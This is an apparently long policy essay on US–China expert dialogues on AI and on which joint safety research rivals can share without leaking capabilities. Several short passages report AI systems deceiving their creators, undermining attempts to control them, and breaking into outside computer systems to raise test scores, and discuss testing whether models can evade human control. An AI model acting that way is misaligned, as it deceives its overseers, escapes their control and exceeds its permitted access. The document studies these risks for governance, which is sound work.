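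Concordia AI's later work answers him better. It found that protection against loss of control was not improving, which Chinese companies would hardly want publicised. Still, a group in Beijing can criticise models more safely than it can criticise the regulator. To judge Concordia AI's independence, readers could look for cases where it says that a Chinese rule is weak or that the authorities have failed to enforce one.

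### How well-meant work can do harm

80,000 Hours warns that one person acting alone can damage the whole field. For example, a foreign student might publish a Chinese website that calls for international inspectors in Chinese data centres and names several professors as supporters. If the authorities took this for a foreign campaign, universities might cancel visits by charities with no connection to the student.

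The danger grows with the number of people who could act. Suppose ten groups each consider a public campaign that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead and causes the harm. If the groups agreed to act only when six of the ten were in favour, the chance of the campaign going ahead would fall to about 1 in 7,000. This is why 80,000 Hours advises people to consult others and avoid acting alone, even when they feel sure they are right.

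But the calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, and groups that rely on the same adviser will tend to make the same mistakes. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Question about contacting EAs in China* sarcastically made this complaint about Todd, writing that he had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic Chinese, and that his caution had delayed most translations "for many years". The commenter gave no evidence that Todd's post caused the delay, though Todd thought the post had some influence. Consultation protects a field best when it includes people who live in China and are willing to disagree with the Western organisations that fund them.

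Specialists who take safety jobs at AI companies may make the companies' models less dangerous, but they may also help the companies release more powerful models sooner, because customers and regulators trust the companies more. Some policy jobs may look good for the world but mostly help the company succeed. 80,000 Hours sees these risks at both American and Chinese companies and does not recommend for or against such jobs in general. It advises people to talk to current staff first, and to join only if the company's leaders already care about the dangers of AI, since a new employee is unlikely to change their minds. A good question to ask staff is whether a safety result has ever delayed a release.

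## Unofficial expert dialogues on AI

Intermediary organisations spend much of their effort getting a few dozen suitable people to meet. Most of these meetings are Track 2 dialogues, which involve only private experts. Two series have enough of a public record to assess. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs one with Tsinghua University on AI in national security. The other is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists write joint statements.

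### How a Track 2 dialogue runs

Usually an institution in each country convenes the talks and picks its own team, and private foundations pay. Conveners like to include retired officials because they can still contact their former colleagues. Colin Kahl, who has headed the American team in the Brookings talks, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) convenes the Chinese side. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (CISS, 2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team and also lists "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Most of the named members are from universities and think tanks, and two are retired senior colonels.

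Many series meet in third countries, where neither side has to host a rival or obtain the other government's visas. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met at least twice in Munich, around a yearly security conference that many officials attend anyway. Meeting in China can make it easier to reach Chinese officials. IDAIS has held two of its five meetings there and none in the United States. After both meetings in China, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials.

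The discussions are private. One common arrangement, the Chatham House Rule, lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Other meetings are entirely off the record, but their results can still be made public. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing and names both delegations.

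Governments learn the results partly from written reports and partly from conversation. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes another series on military AI, which met in May 2024. Before leaving, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon policy and emerging technology officials and arranged to meet them again afterwards. One participant described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese team did the same.

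That team was finishing proposed standards for testing military AI, including a part on accidents. Neither country is likely to let the other investigate a failure of its weapons, so the experts were working out how each should investigate its own failures and assure the other that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed.

These dialogues are of little use if the Chinese participants can only repeat official positions, and the public evidence on how freely they can speak is mixed. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public webinar with members of both teams. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, nobody answered at first. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American member, then said that Washington had published its policies and the group was still waiting for similar documents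 from Beijing. The Chinese panellists spoke much more openly about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in general). Lu Chuanying did not expect current methods to produce it, and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described a fierce debate among Chinese experts.

People seem less guarded in private. An American in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that a Chinese official once suggested a 75% safety level for a weapon and asked whether the remaining risk meant one dead American. The official may have been joking, but a ministry probably did not script the remark. The American assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence. He did not mind, because he wanted his views to reach the Chinese government and thought a spy's report would get them there faster.

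### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The series grew out of a peace forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Xiao recalled at the webinar that, after a session on AI, people from Brookings approached the head of CISS, the former vice minister Fu Ying. The first round took place that October, and the teams had held 12 rounds by February 2025, meeting online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, have funded the talks.

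Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, worried that ignorance would worsen an arms race. If each side thinks the other does not understand how military AI can fail, each will expect its rival to field unsafe systems quickly and have a reason to cut its own testing to keep up. Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos had more effect than most of the teams' other work, because they made it harder to argue that the other side was unaware of the dangers. He also credited the dinners and a decision to publish nothing for the first few years.

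By the spring of 2024 the teams had agreed on several principles, which Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* sets out. Weapons that use AI should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to use proportionate force. Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would object to these principles, and the word "appropriate" leaves most hard cases unresolved.

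### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams then tried to agree on terminology. The Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, with 25 appearing on both lists. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), the experts were still planning a joint glossary that September. Xiao has said that they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

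In August 2024 the teams instead published two parallel glossaries, each with one side's definitions. CISS had by then described the 25 shared terms as jointly interpreted, which seems to overstate the agreement. The organisers argue that a single compromise definition would have hidden the differences they wanted to understand. This is a reasonable argument, since the two sides in the Thailand series misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing, partly because the Chinese might use "platform" where the Americans used "system".

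The American text, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population (about 1.6 billion people), or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. Researchers on catastrophic risk normally reserve the term for extinction or a disaster just as permanent. An American from an AI safety charity and an American from this dialogue could therefore misunderstand each other, even though they share a language.

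Progress has been slow. The American team added nine terms in March 2025, including "loss of control", and one more in January 2026. Its definitions are unofficial, and Brookings notes that government policy will override them.

### Scenario exercises

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios. The first were short hypothetical cases meant to get people away from prepared remarks. Later the experts played full games in mixed teams of Chinese and Americans. In one type of game, an AI-enabled weapon makes a mistake during a conventional war and the players have to stop the fighting from spreading. Schneider did not reveal which country had made the mistake, so that nobody had to defend their own country.

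The two sides took turns writing the scenarios. Schneider found their choice of subjects informative, since each side wrote about the dangers it feared most. Lu, who took part in the games, said that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping humans in the loop.

In a similar exercise in the Thailand series, a weapon from "Green-Land" hits a plane from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot because of a fault in the algorithm. The players quickly saw that Blue-Land would never believe this explanation unless Green-Land could show how it had tested the weapon. The American who described the exercise called it an eye-opener for the Chinese team, which had preferred to discuss broad principles. This is only one side's account, but the exercise plausibly led to the team's later work on testing standards.

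### The organisers' account from Geneva

In summer 2026, R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, appeared with Xiao at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) records Edelman's conversation there with Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre. Edelman said that the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. Both governments feared that AI could start a conflict neither wanted, and that terrorists or criminals could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

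Hass admitted that some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing, and said that progress came in jumps. That makes the series hard to judge from any one round, and the claim of progress hard to disprove, because the organisers can always describe a year without results as a gap before the next jump.

He also asked Edelman the sceptics' question of why people outside government should be able to help at all. Edelman answered that serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies. Outsiders can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and the governments can adopt the results or deny any connection with them. On this view, Track 2 meetings are useful because nothing said at them binds anyone, though somebody in government then has to take up the ideas.

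### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The best candidate for such a case dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never made this statement before.

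The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle at least half a year earlier, and both had members who knew senior officials. At the webinar two months after the Lima summit, Kahl said that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but did not quite claim that they had got it from the dialogue. Forrest, who helped pay for the talks, did claim this, and credited the progress to the publication of a common glossary. That explanation is unlikely, because there was no common glossary, only separate ones published less than three months before the summit.

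A participant in the Thailand series believed that without Track 2 talks, the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 would probably not have produced results on AI. The participant argued that officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they would recommend it to their leaders. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, states more generally that the results of Track 2 initiatives have informed official negotiations.

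There are other explanations for the Lima statement. The United States had already published the principle as its own policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so American officials had little need for a think tank to suggest it. They also had direct contact with Beijing, including two days of talks in August 2024 between Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese account of those talks pointed to a further round of government talks on AI. The White House mentioned the earlier government dialogue and two UN resolutions as background to the Lima discussion of AI, but did not mention expert talks.

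GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that the agreement also followed months of resistance. That the governments were still arguing suggests the experts had not settled the matter by the spring. More probably, the dialogue showed Chinese officials that the principle was harmless and that their own specialists accepted it, and diplomats then had to bargain over whether and when Xi would endorse it. Only a Chinese official's memoir or an internal paper could confirm this, because a channel that governments can deny any connection with seldom leaves proof of its influence.

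The statement by Biden and Xi is narrow. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. The presidents promised no inspections and did not mention AI in early warning systems, where an error could lead a human to order a strike based on false information. Chinese experts were still discussing that danger on a CISS podcast in May 2026.

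### IDAIS and its five statements

IDAIS covers advanced AI in general and relies more on scientific prestige than on former officials. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that the research non-profit organised the meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum has since taken over as host.

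The 19 signatories of the first statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known proposal, a set of red lines. These red lines, listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, would bar anyone from developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The 24 signatories included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), the head of research at ByteDance and three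 leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" the next day, according to IDAIS.

TC260's standard urging caution about models that deceive people or replicate themselves dates from the end of February 2024. Some Chinese regulators evidently had similar concerns before the scientists arrived, so later Chinese rules that resemble the red lines were not necessarily influenced by them.

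In Venice that September, 31 people signed a statement on how to enforce the red lines. They proposed that countries set up bodies to prepare for AI emergencies, and that developers be required to show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines. The signatories were willing to make market access depend on compliance, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Fortune (2024) reported that they also wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to fund independent research on how to check developers' and states' claims. Futurism complained that the statement was clearer about remedies than about risks. That is fair to the Venice text on its own, though the Beijing statement had been quite specific about the risks.

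The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. The 32 signatories of its statement cited evidence that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and called for an international body to coordinate standards for red lines that others could verify. They also wanted research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add protection later.

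Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the latest meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the meeting's full statement. In an unusually precise forecast for such a document, the signatories predicted that, on current trends, people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year.

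Their proposals were more detailed too:

- **Release of models.** Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would put this into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises.
- **Access.** Trusted defenders would get the most capable models early so that they could repair weaknesses, and other users might have to prove their identity.
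- **Open-weight models.** Developers would remove the most dangerous biological material from the training data, because nobody can recall such a model after release.
- **DNA synthesis.** Governments would coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

The London statement moved the emphasis from loss of control over AI systems to their misuse by criminals and terrorists, although the signatories still described loss of control as a future danger. Misuse by outsiders is easier for two rival governments to discuss, because neither has to admit that its own laboratories are the problem. Edelman and Hass found the same common ground in Geneva, and Xiao has called misuse the most promising area for early cooperation.

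### The same few people

Many people signed more than one of these statements. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the three earlier statements. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had signed all three. Outside IDAIS, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on making AI systems safe, lists at least eight IDAIS signatories on its steering committee, along with Meserole, who helped start the Brookings talks.

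Organisers regard continuity as a strength. Kahl praised the "consistent teams" in his dialogue, and Meserole thought the series had coped with the pandemic because its members already knew one another. Xiao said nearly 30 Chinese experts contribute to the Brookings dialogue, though not all can attend every round. Famous scientists can get meetings with ministers.

When people who were worried in 2023 sign another statement in 2025, outsiders learn little about what anyone else thinks. Company representation is the bigger gap. Nobody signed any of the first four IDAIS statements as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba, although one Anthropic researcher signed twice. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy both supplied signatories in Beijing and Venice, but neither did in Shanghai, a few months after the United States put them on its Entity List. The listing does not prevent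 anyone from signing a statement, and their absence may have another cause, but it is what one would expect if institutions had become more cautious.

### How many dialogues there are

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that Chinese and Western groups have held "a dozen such discussions" since 2023, across Track 1.5 and Track 2. This is almost certainly too low as a number of meetings, but more believable as the number of separate series. IDAIS had met five times by the time Thorbecke wrote, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams held four rounds between February 2024 and February 2025 alone. The Thailand meeting and the digital economy talks in Beijing bring the total to 11, not counting any talks that Concordia AI or Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has joined.

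A complete count of these dialogues would be difficult because some never become public. The digital economy series was already on its eighth round in October 2025, and the Brookings series was not public for its first few years.

### Whether talking replaces acting

Official US–China talks on AI stopped after one meeting in May 2024, and the two presidents did not agree to resume them until May 2026. Experts kept meeting throughout. A critic could argue that these contacts let both governments feel that somebody was dealing with the problem. Edelman replied in Geneva that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake, and Xiao replied at the 2025 webinar that scholars should do the research in advance while governments are not ready to talk. Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) discusses the objection in a segment headed "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?"

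The objection is weak for governments, since private talks that few voters have heard of are poor cover for inaction. It is stronger for companies, because signing a list of red lines requires nothing of a developer and makes it look good. Yet only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites. There is no sign that companies whose staff sign statements test less than others, but the statements include no way to check whether they test more. The organisers could fix that fairly easily by asking company signatories to report each year on what they had tested.

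Xiao's complaint in September 2026 that researchers are losing safe places to meet also applies to these talks. Taking part can cause political, regulatory or reputational trouble for researchers and their employers. This matters to governments because officials have the power to act in a crisis, but most of the knowledge about frontier AI is in companies and universities, so officials need a way to hear from experts there. Xiao asks both governments not to announce new sanctions just before official talks.

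The best-known dialogue series have survived so far. IDAIS met in London in April 2026, and Xiao and Edelman appeared on stage together in Geneva that summer. The shortage of safe venues probably hurts younger researchers most, because they don't have a Turing Award or a former minister's backing to protect them if someone at home objects to the trip.

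## Joint technical work on AI safety and the risk of leaking capabilities

Joint research on AI safety is riskier than signing a list of red lines, which scientists can do without revealing anything their employers want to keep secret. Research partners have to explain methods, share software or give each other access to models, and some of what they share may help the other side build more powerful or more dangerous systems. This is called capability leakage, and it is the main technical objection to working with a rival on AI safety.

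### How safety research can leak capabilities

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This can teach a chatbot to refuse to help a burglar. It also makes the chatbot better at doing what its users ask, so a company would want the method even if it did not care about safety. RAND points out that RLHF works just as well when the raters reward Communist Party ideology as when they reward support for freedom.

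Other leaks take longer to appear. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mainly so that developers can judge whether it is safe to use. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. These designs are no safer than the old ones, but they are easier to use for developers short of computing power, as many in China are. Tests can also leak capabilities, because a developer could train a model on a test of how well models carry out cyberattacks.

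A safety method can also increase danger by making people trust a model with more responsibility. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. An army that had kept an erratic model away from its weapons might connect a somewhat more reliable one to them, and that model could still fail during a crisis.

### The comparison with nuclear locks

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about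 the weapons.

RAND stresses that the sharing succeeded partly because American and Soviet experts already knew one another. The United States later had good reasons to share the technology with China and Pakistan, but a lack of earlier contact hindered this. RAND therefore advises building relationships with Chinese specialists now.

That advice is more convincing than the comparison between locks and AI safety methods, because RLHF improves the product itself, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more destructive. The locks did share one drawback with those methods, though. American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had firmer control over them.

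The United States also had a working lock to offer. No AI developer has an equally dependable way to control a very capable model, so Chinese and Western researchers would have to invent one together, and they would probably reveal more to each other than if they handed over a finished design. The American government could also decide for itself whether to share the lock, whereas many of today's AI methods are held by private companies with commercial reasons to keep them secret.

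### Sorting topics by what they reveal

RAND's solution is to favour less technical subjects. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) sets out in more detail which subjects Chinese and American experts can safely discuss. It was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that had looked for Chinese counterparts to the AI safety institutes.

They distinguish two harms. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, and is close to capability leakage. Dual-use systems can serve both civilian and military ends, or both good and harmful ones. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's or a developer's systems already are. For example, an engineer who mentions that her company's unreleased model can find serious software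 flaws has disclosed a capability, though her listeners haven't learned how to reproduce it.

Listeners can also infer a developer's capabilities from what its staff say about safety work. If staff say they have started testing whether their models can help with biological weapons, the other side may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the developer's newest model is close to being able to help.

Guest and Williams then ask of each topic whether a useful discussion would require unpublished technical details or unpublished information about capabilities. If it requires neither, they class the topic as lower risk. Most themes contain both safer and riskier topics:

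| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from outside audits | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | When researchers should hold back publication | How a developer protects its model from theft |
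| Routes to catastrophe | Published research on deceptive models | Hazards seen in an unreleased model |
| Technical safety | Stopping models from seeking power, or detecting abnormal behaviour | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Testing | Whether a model can evade human control | Whether a model can help build a weapon |

The most useful part of this method is its distinction between tests for weapons knowledge and tests for whether a model can evade its developers. Testers usually use special prompts or extra training to bring out a dangerous ability as strongly as possible, so explaining a test partly explains how to produce the ability. A rival could use better weapons knowledge against the country that shared it. Guest and Williams found it harder to imagine how a rival could directly attack another country with a model that evades its own developers, although they accepted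 that tests for evasion might also help people build more capable AI agents.

This looks less reassuring than it did in 2024. Models have since broken into outside computer systems to raise their test scores, as TC260 noted in its latest framework. An agent with those skills could also attack a hospital's network.

The method leaves out the risk that attending a meeting makes participants easier targets for spies, and it does not weigh the danger of a leak against the accidents that sharing might prevent. Disclosure can even be useful, since governments sometimes reveal what their weapons can do in order to calm a rival or reach an arms control agreement. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race to build advanced AI more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

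### Four risks and four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues apply a similar test to research projects. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means agreeing on a goal and pursuing it separately, as 27 countries and the European Union did when they signed a ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024. Collaboration means doing the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model.

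They check each area of research against four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere. It could improve a rival's systems relative to one's own, which matters most to whichever country is ahead. It could expose secrets about other important technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. And it could let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

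The four areas are verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, or about the chips and data centres behind it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave. Bucknall and colleagues rate them as follows:

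| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival gain ground | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

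They conclude that verification and protocols may suit rivals best, but do not advise against the other two. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and another group might easily put the line between "minimal" and "moderate" elsewhere. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese officials might be more worried about backdoors, for example, if Americans had written the shared software. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and so has an interest in finding topics that rivals can work on together.

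The ratings also don't measure benefits. Protocols are rated so well largely because writing down what everyone already knows reveals little. Some could still be valuable. For example, if China and the United States defined AI incidents in the same way, each could understand the other's records. RAND thinks Americans could learn from Chinese practice here, because all three AI regulations China had in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

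But protocols can become political, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that both states and companies have used standards bodies to advance their own interests. A standard that favours one country's companies can do harm even if no capabilities leak.

### Checking compliance with an agreement

Suppose China and the United States agree that developers must report any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Researchers from both countries then try to design a way to check that developers comply.

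Verifying how much computing power a training run used does not improve the resulting model, so this work is unlikely to advance AI in general. Some kinds of verification could reveal properties of a model unknown to its developers, but the partners can leave those out.

A rival should also gain little advantage, because the two sides can agree beforehand on what the check will show, which in this case might be only whether the run stayed below the limit. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

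The other two risks are somewhat higher. If the check depends on a device attached to the chips, its designers may need to know a lot about those chips. Inspectors who visit a data centre might also learn how its owners protect it. Devices that work with any chip would avoid part of this problem. One side could also sabotage the system by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for flaws would make this harder to hide.

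Each country is more likely to trust a system that its own researchers helped to build, which is a particular reason to do this work jointly. But methods for checking computing power are at an early stage, and they would have to withstand physical tampering. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification have long been used for ordinary software, but they do not yet work for language models. For now, the partners would mostly share research ideas, but a working inspection system could expose far more.

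### Testing for help with biological weapons

Suppose the same researchers want to test whether new models would help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. To write a good test, they need specialists who know which steps most amateurs fail at. The questions and correct answers would amount to a list of those steps and how to get past them. An American biologist could hardly share the test with a Chinese laboratory, or the other way round, without exposing sensitive knowledge.

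The methods used to get the best performance out of a model are also sensitive. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" was found to greatly improve its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A similar trick discovered while testing whether a model can help with weapons might make a rival's model more useful for both ordinary work and weapons. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use the test scores to see whether they were getting closer. If the partners tested an unreleased model together, one of them might tamper with it, though Bucknall and colleagues think this would be hard to do entirely unnoticed.

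The ratings in the table cover evaluations as a whole. Bucknall and colleagues single out weapons and cyberattacks as the sensitive subjects, so this test would be riskier than most. A joint test of whether models make false or biased statements would be much less risky.

The two projects differ mainly in purpose. A verification system checks a claim that both sides have already agreed to discuss, while a test for dangerous abilities looks for something that nobody knows yet. An attacker could use both the test's result and its method.

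This causes a practical problem, because misuse by terrorists is one of the easiest subjects for Chinese and American experts to agree on. The tests in which they have the strongest shared interest are therefore also the most dangerous to exchange. One solution is for the two countries to agree on when a developer must test for biological dangers and what result should delay a release, while each could write its own test and keep the questions secret. Guest and Williams count the governance of testing as a lower-risk topic. Early trials cited by Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that secure computing systems can run a test while keeping its data private.

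Guest and Williams mention one exception. Sharing even the sensitive tests might make a country safer if its rival seemed likely to cause an AI accident but unlikely to use AI as a weapon. They do not estimate how likely this situation is, and few American officials would want to rely on it.

### Where Chinese and American documents agree

Joint work on a topic that is safe to share can still fail if the two sides see the problem differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents they collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models, but not international declarations, because the researchers wanted to see what each side told its audience at home.

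Bilingual researchers read the original texts line by line and labelled every passage that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI. They found 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often they had initially agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

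The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users knowing too little about how a system works. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and other outside groups. It was moderate on most of the remaining subjects, including bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, outside audits and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and limits on data or computing power.

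"Moderate" often means that the two sides use similar words for different things. On dangerous capabilities, American documents focused on how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. CAICT, the Chinese ministry's think tank, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed that topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. An early version of a TC260 standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. On outside audits, American companies promised independent testing as a check on themselves, whereas Alibaba's white paper described outside testing as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

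The American half of this comparison is badly out of date. Nine executive branch documents account for 161 of the 189 American passages (85%). Many of these came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that much of American policy has continued under both presidents, including the government's interest in technical standards and its willingness to hold some talks with China. That is true of standards, but findings that relied on the Biden order, such as the overlap on registering powerful models, are still out of date.

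The gap over dangerous capabilities has probably narrowed on the Chinese side. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the dangers of combining AI with biology.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments handle tests related to national security, while standards bodies discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for ordinary commercial products. This fits well with the ratings from Bucknall and colleagues, though Saad Siddiqui helped lead both studies. Siddiqui and colleagues also suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops ways to label AI-generated media, should admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. Labelling raises few security problems, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe. They acknowledge that the subjects with the most overlap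 may not be the most valuable to discuss.

### Joint papers

Chinese and American scientists were working together long before anyone designed these tests. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and has stayed ahead since. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

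These figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research by country. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the figures end before most of the recent growth in Chinese safety research and before the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai on its Entity List. The figures don't show whether political pressure has since reduced joint work.

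Cross-border research has advanced capabilities in the past. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, introduced deep residual networks, a design that made neural networks much more capable. Developers everywhere benefited because the team published it. This was not purely a loss for the United States, since an American company employed the researchers.

### Shared reports and research agendas

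Reviews of published research are among the safest forms of joint work, and Bucknall and colleagues include them under protocols. The main example is the series of international scientific reports on AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the May 2024 interim edition, along with the European Union and the United Nations. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition in February 2026, according to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors.

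Such a report gives both governments a common account of the evidence, which matters if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. It cannot include much of what companies know about their unreleased models, and governments may press for wording that suits them.

Joint research agendas go a little further by setting out what scientists should study next. The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, sorts the open problems into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use. Its contributors also looked for research that competitors would have reason to share, such as some verification methods and standards for managing risk. They reached much the same conclusion as Bucknall and colleagues, though Bengio and some others worked on both.

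Another agenda, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It sets out unsolved problems in how developers manage the risks of their most capable models. Brian Tse of Concordia AI is one of its 29 authors, most of whom work at Western institutions.

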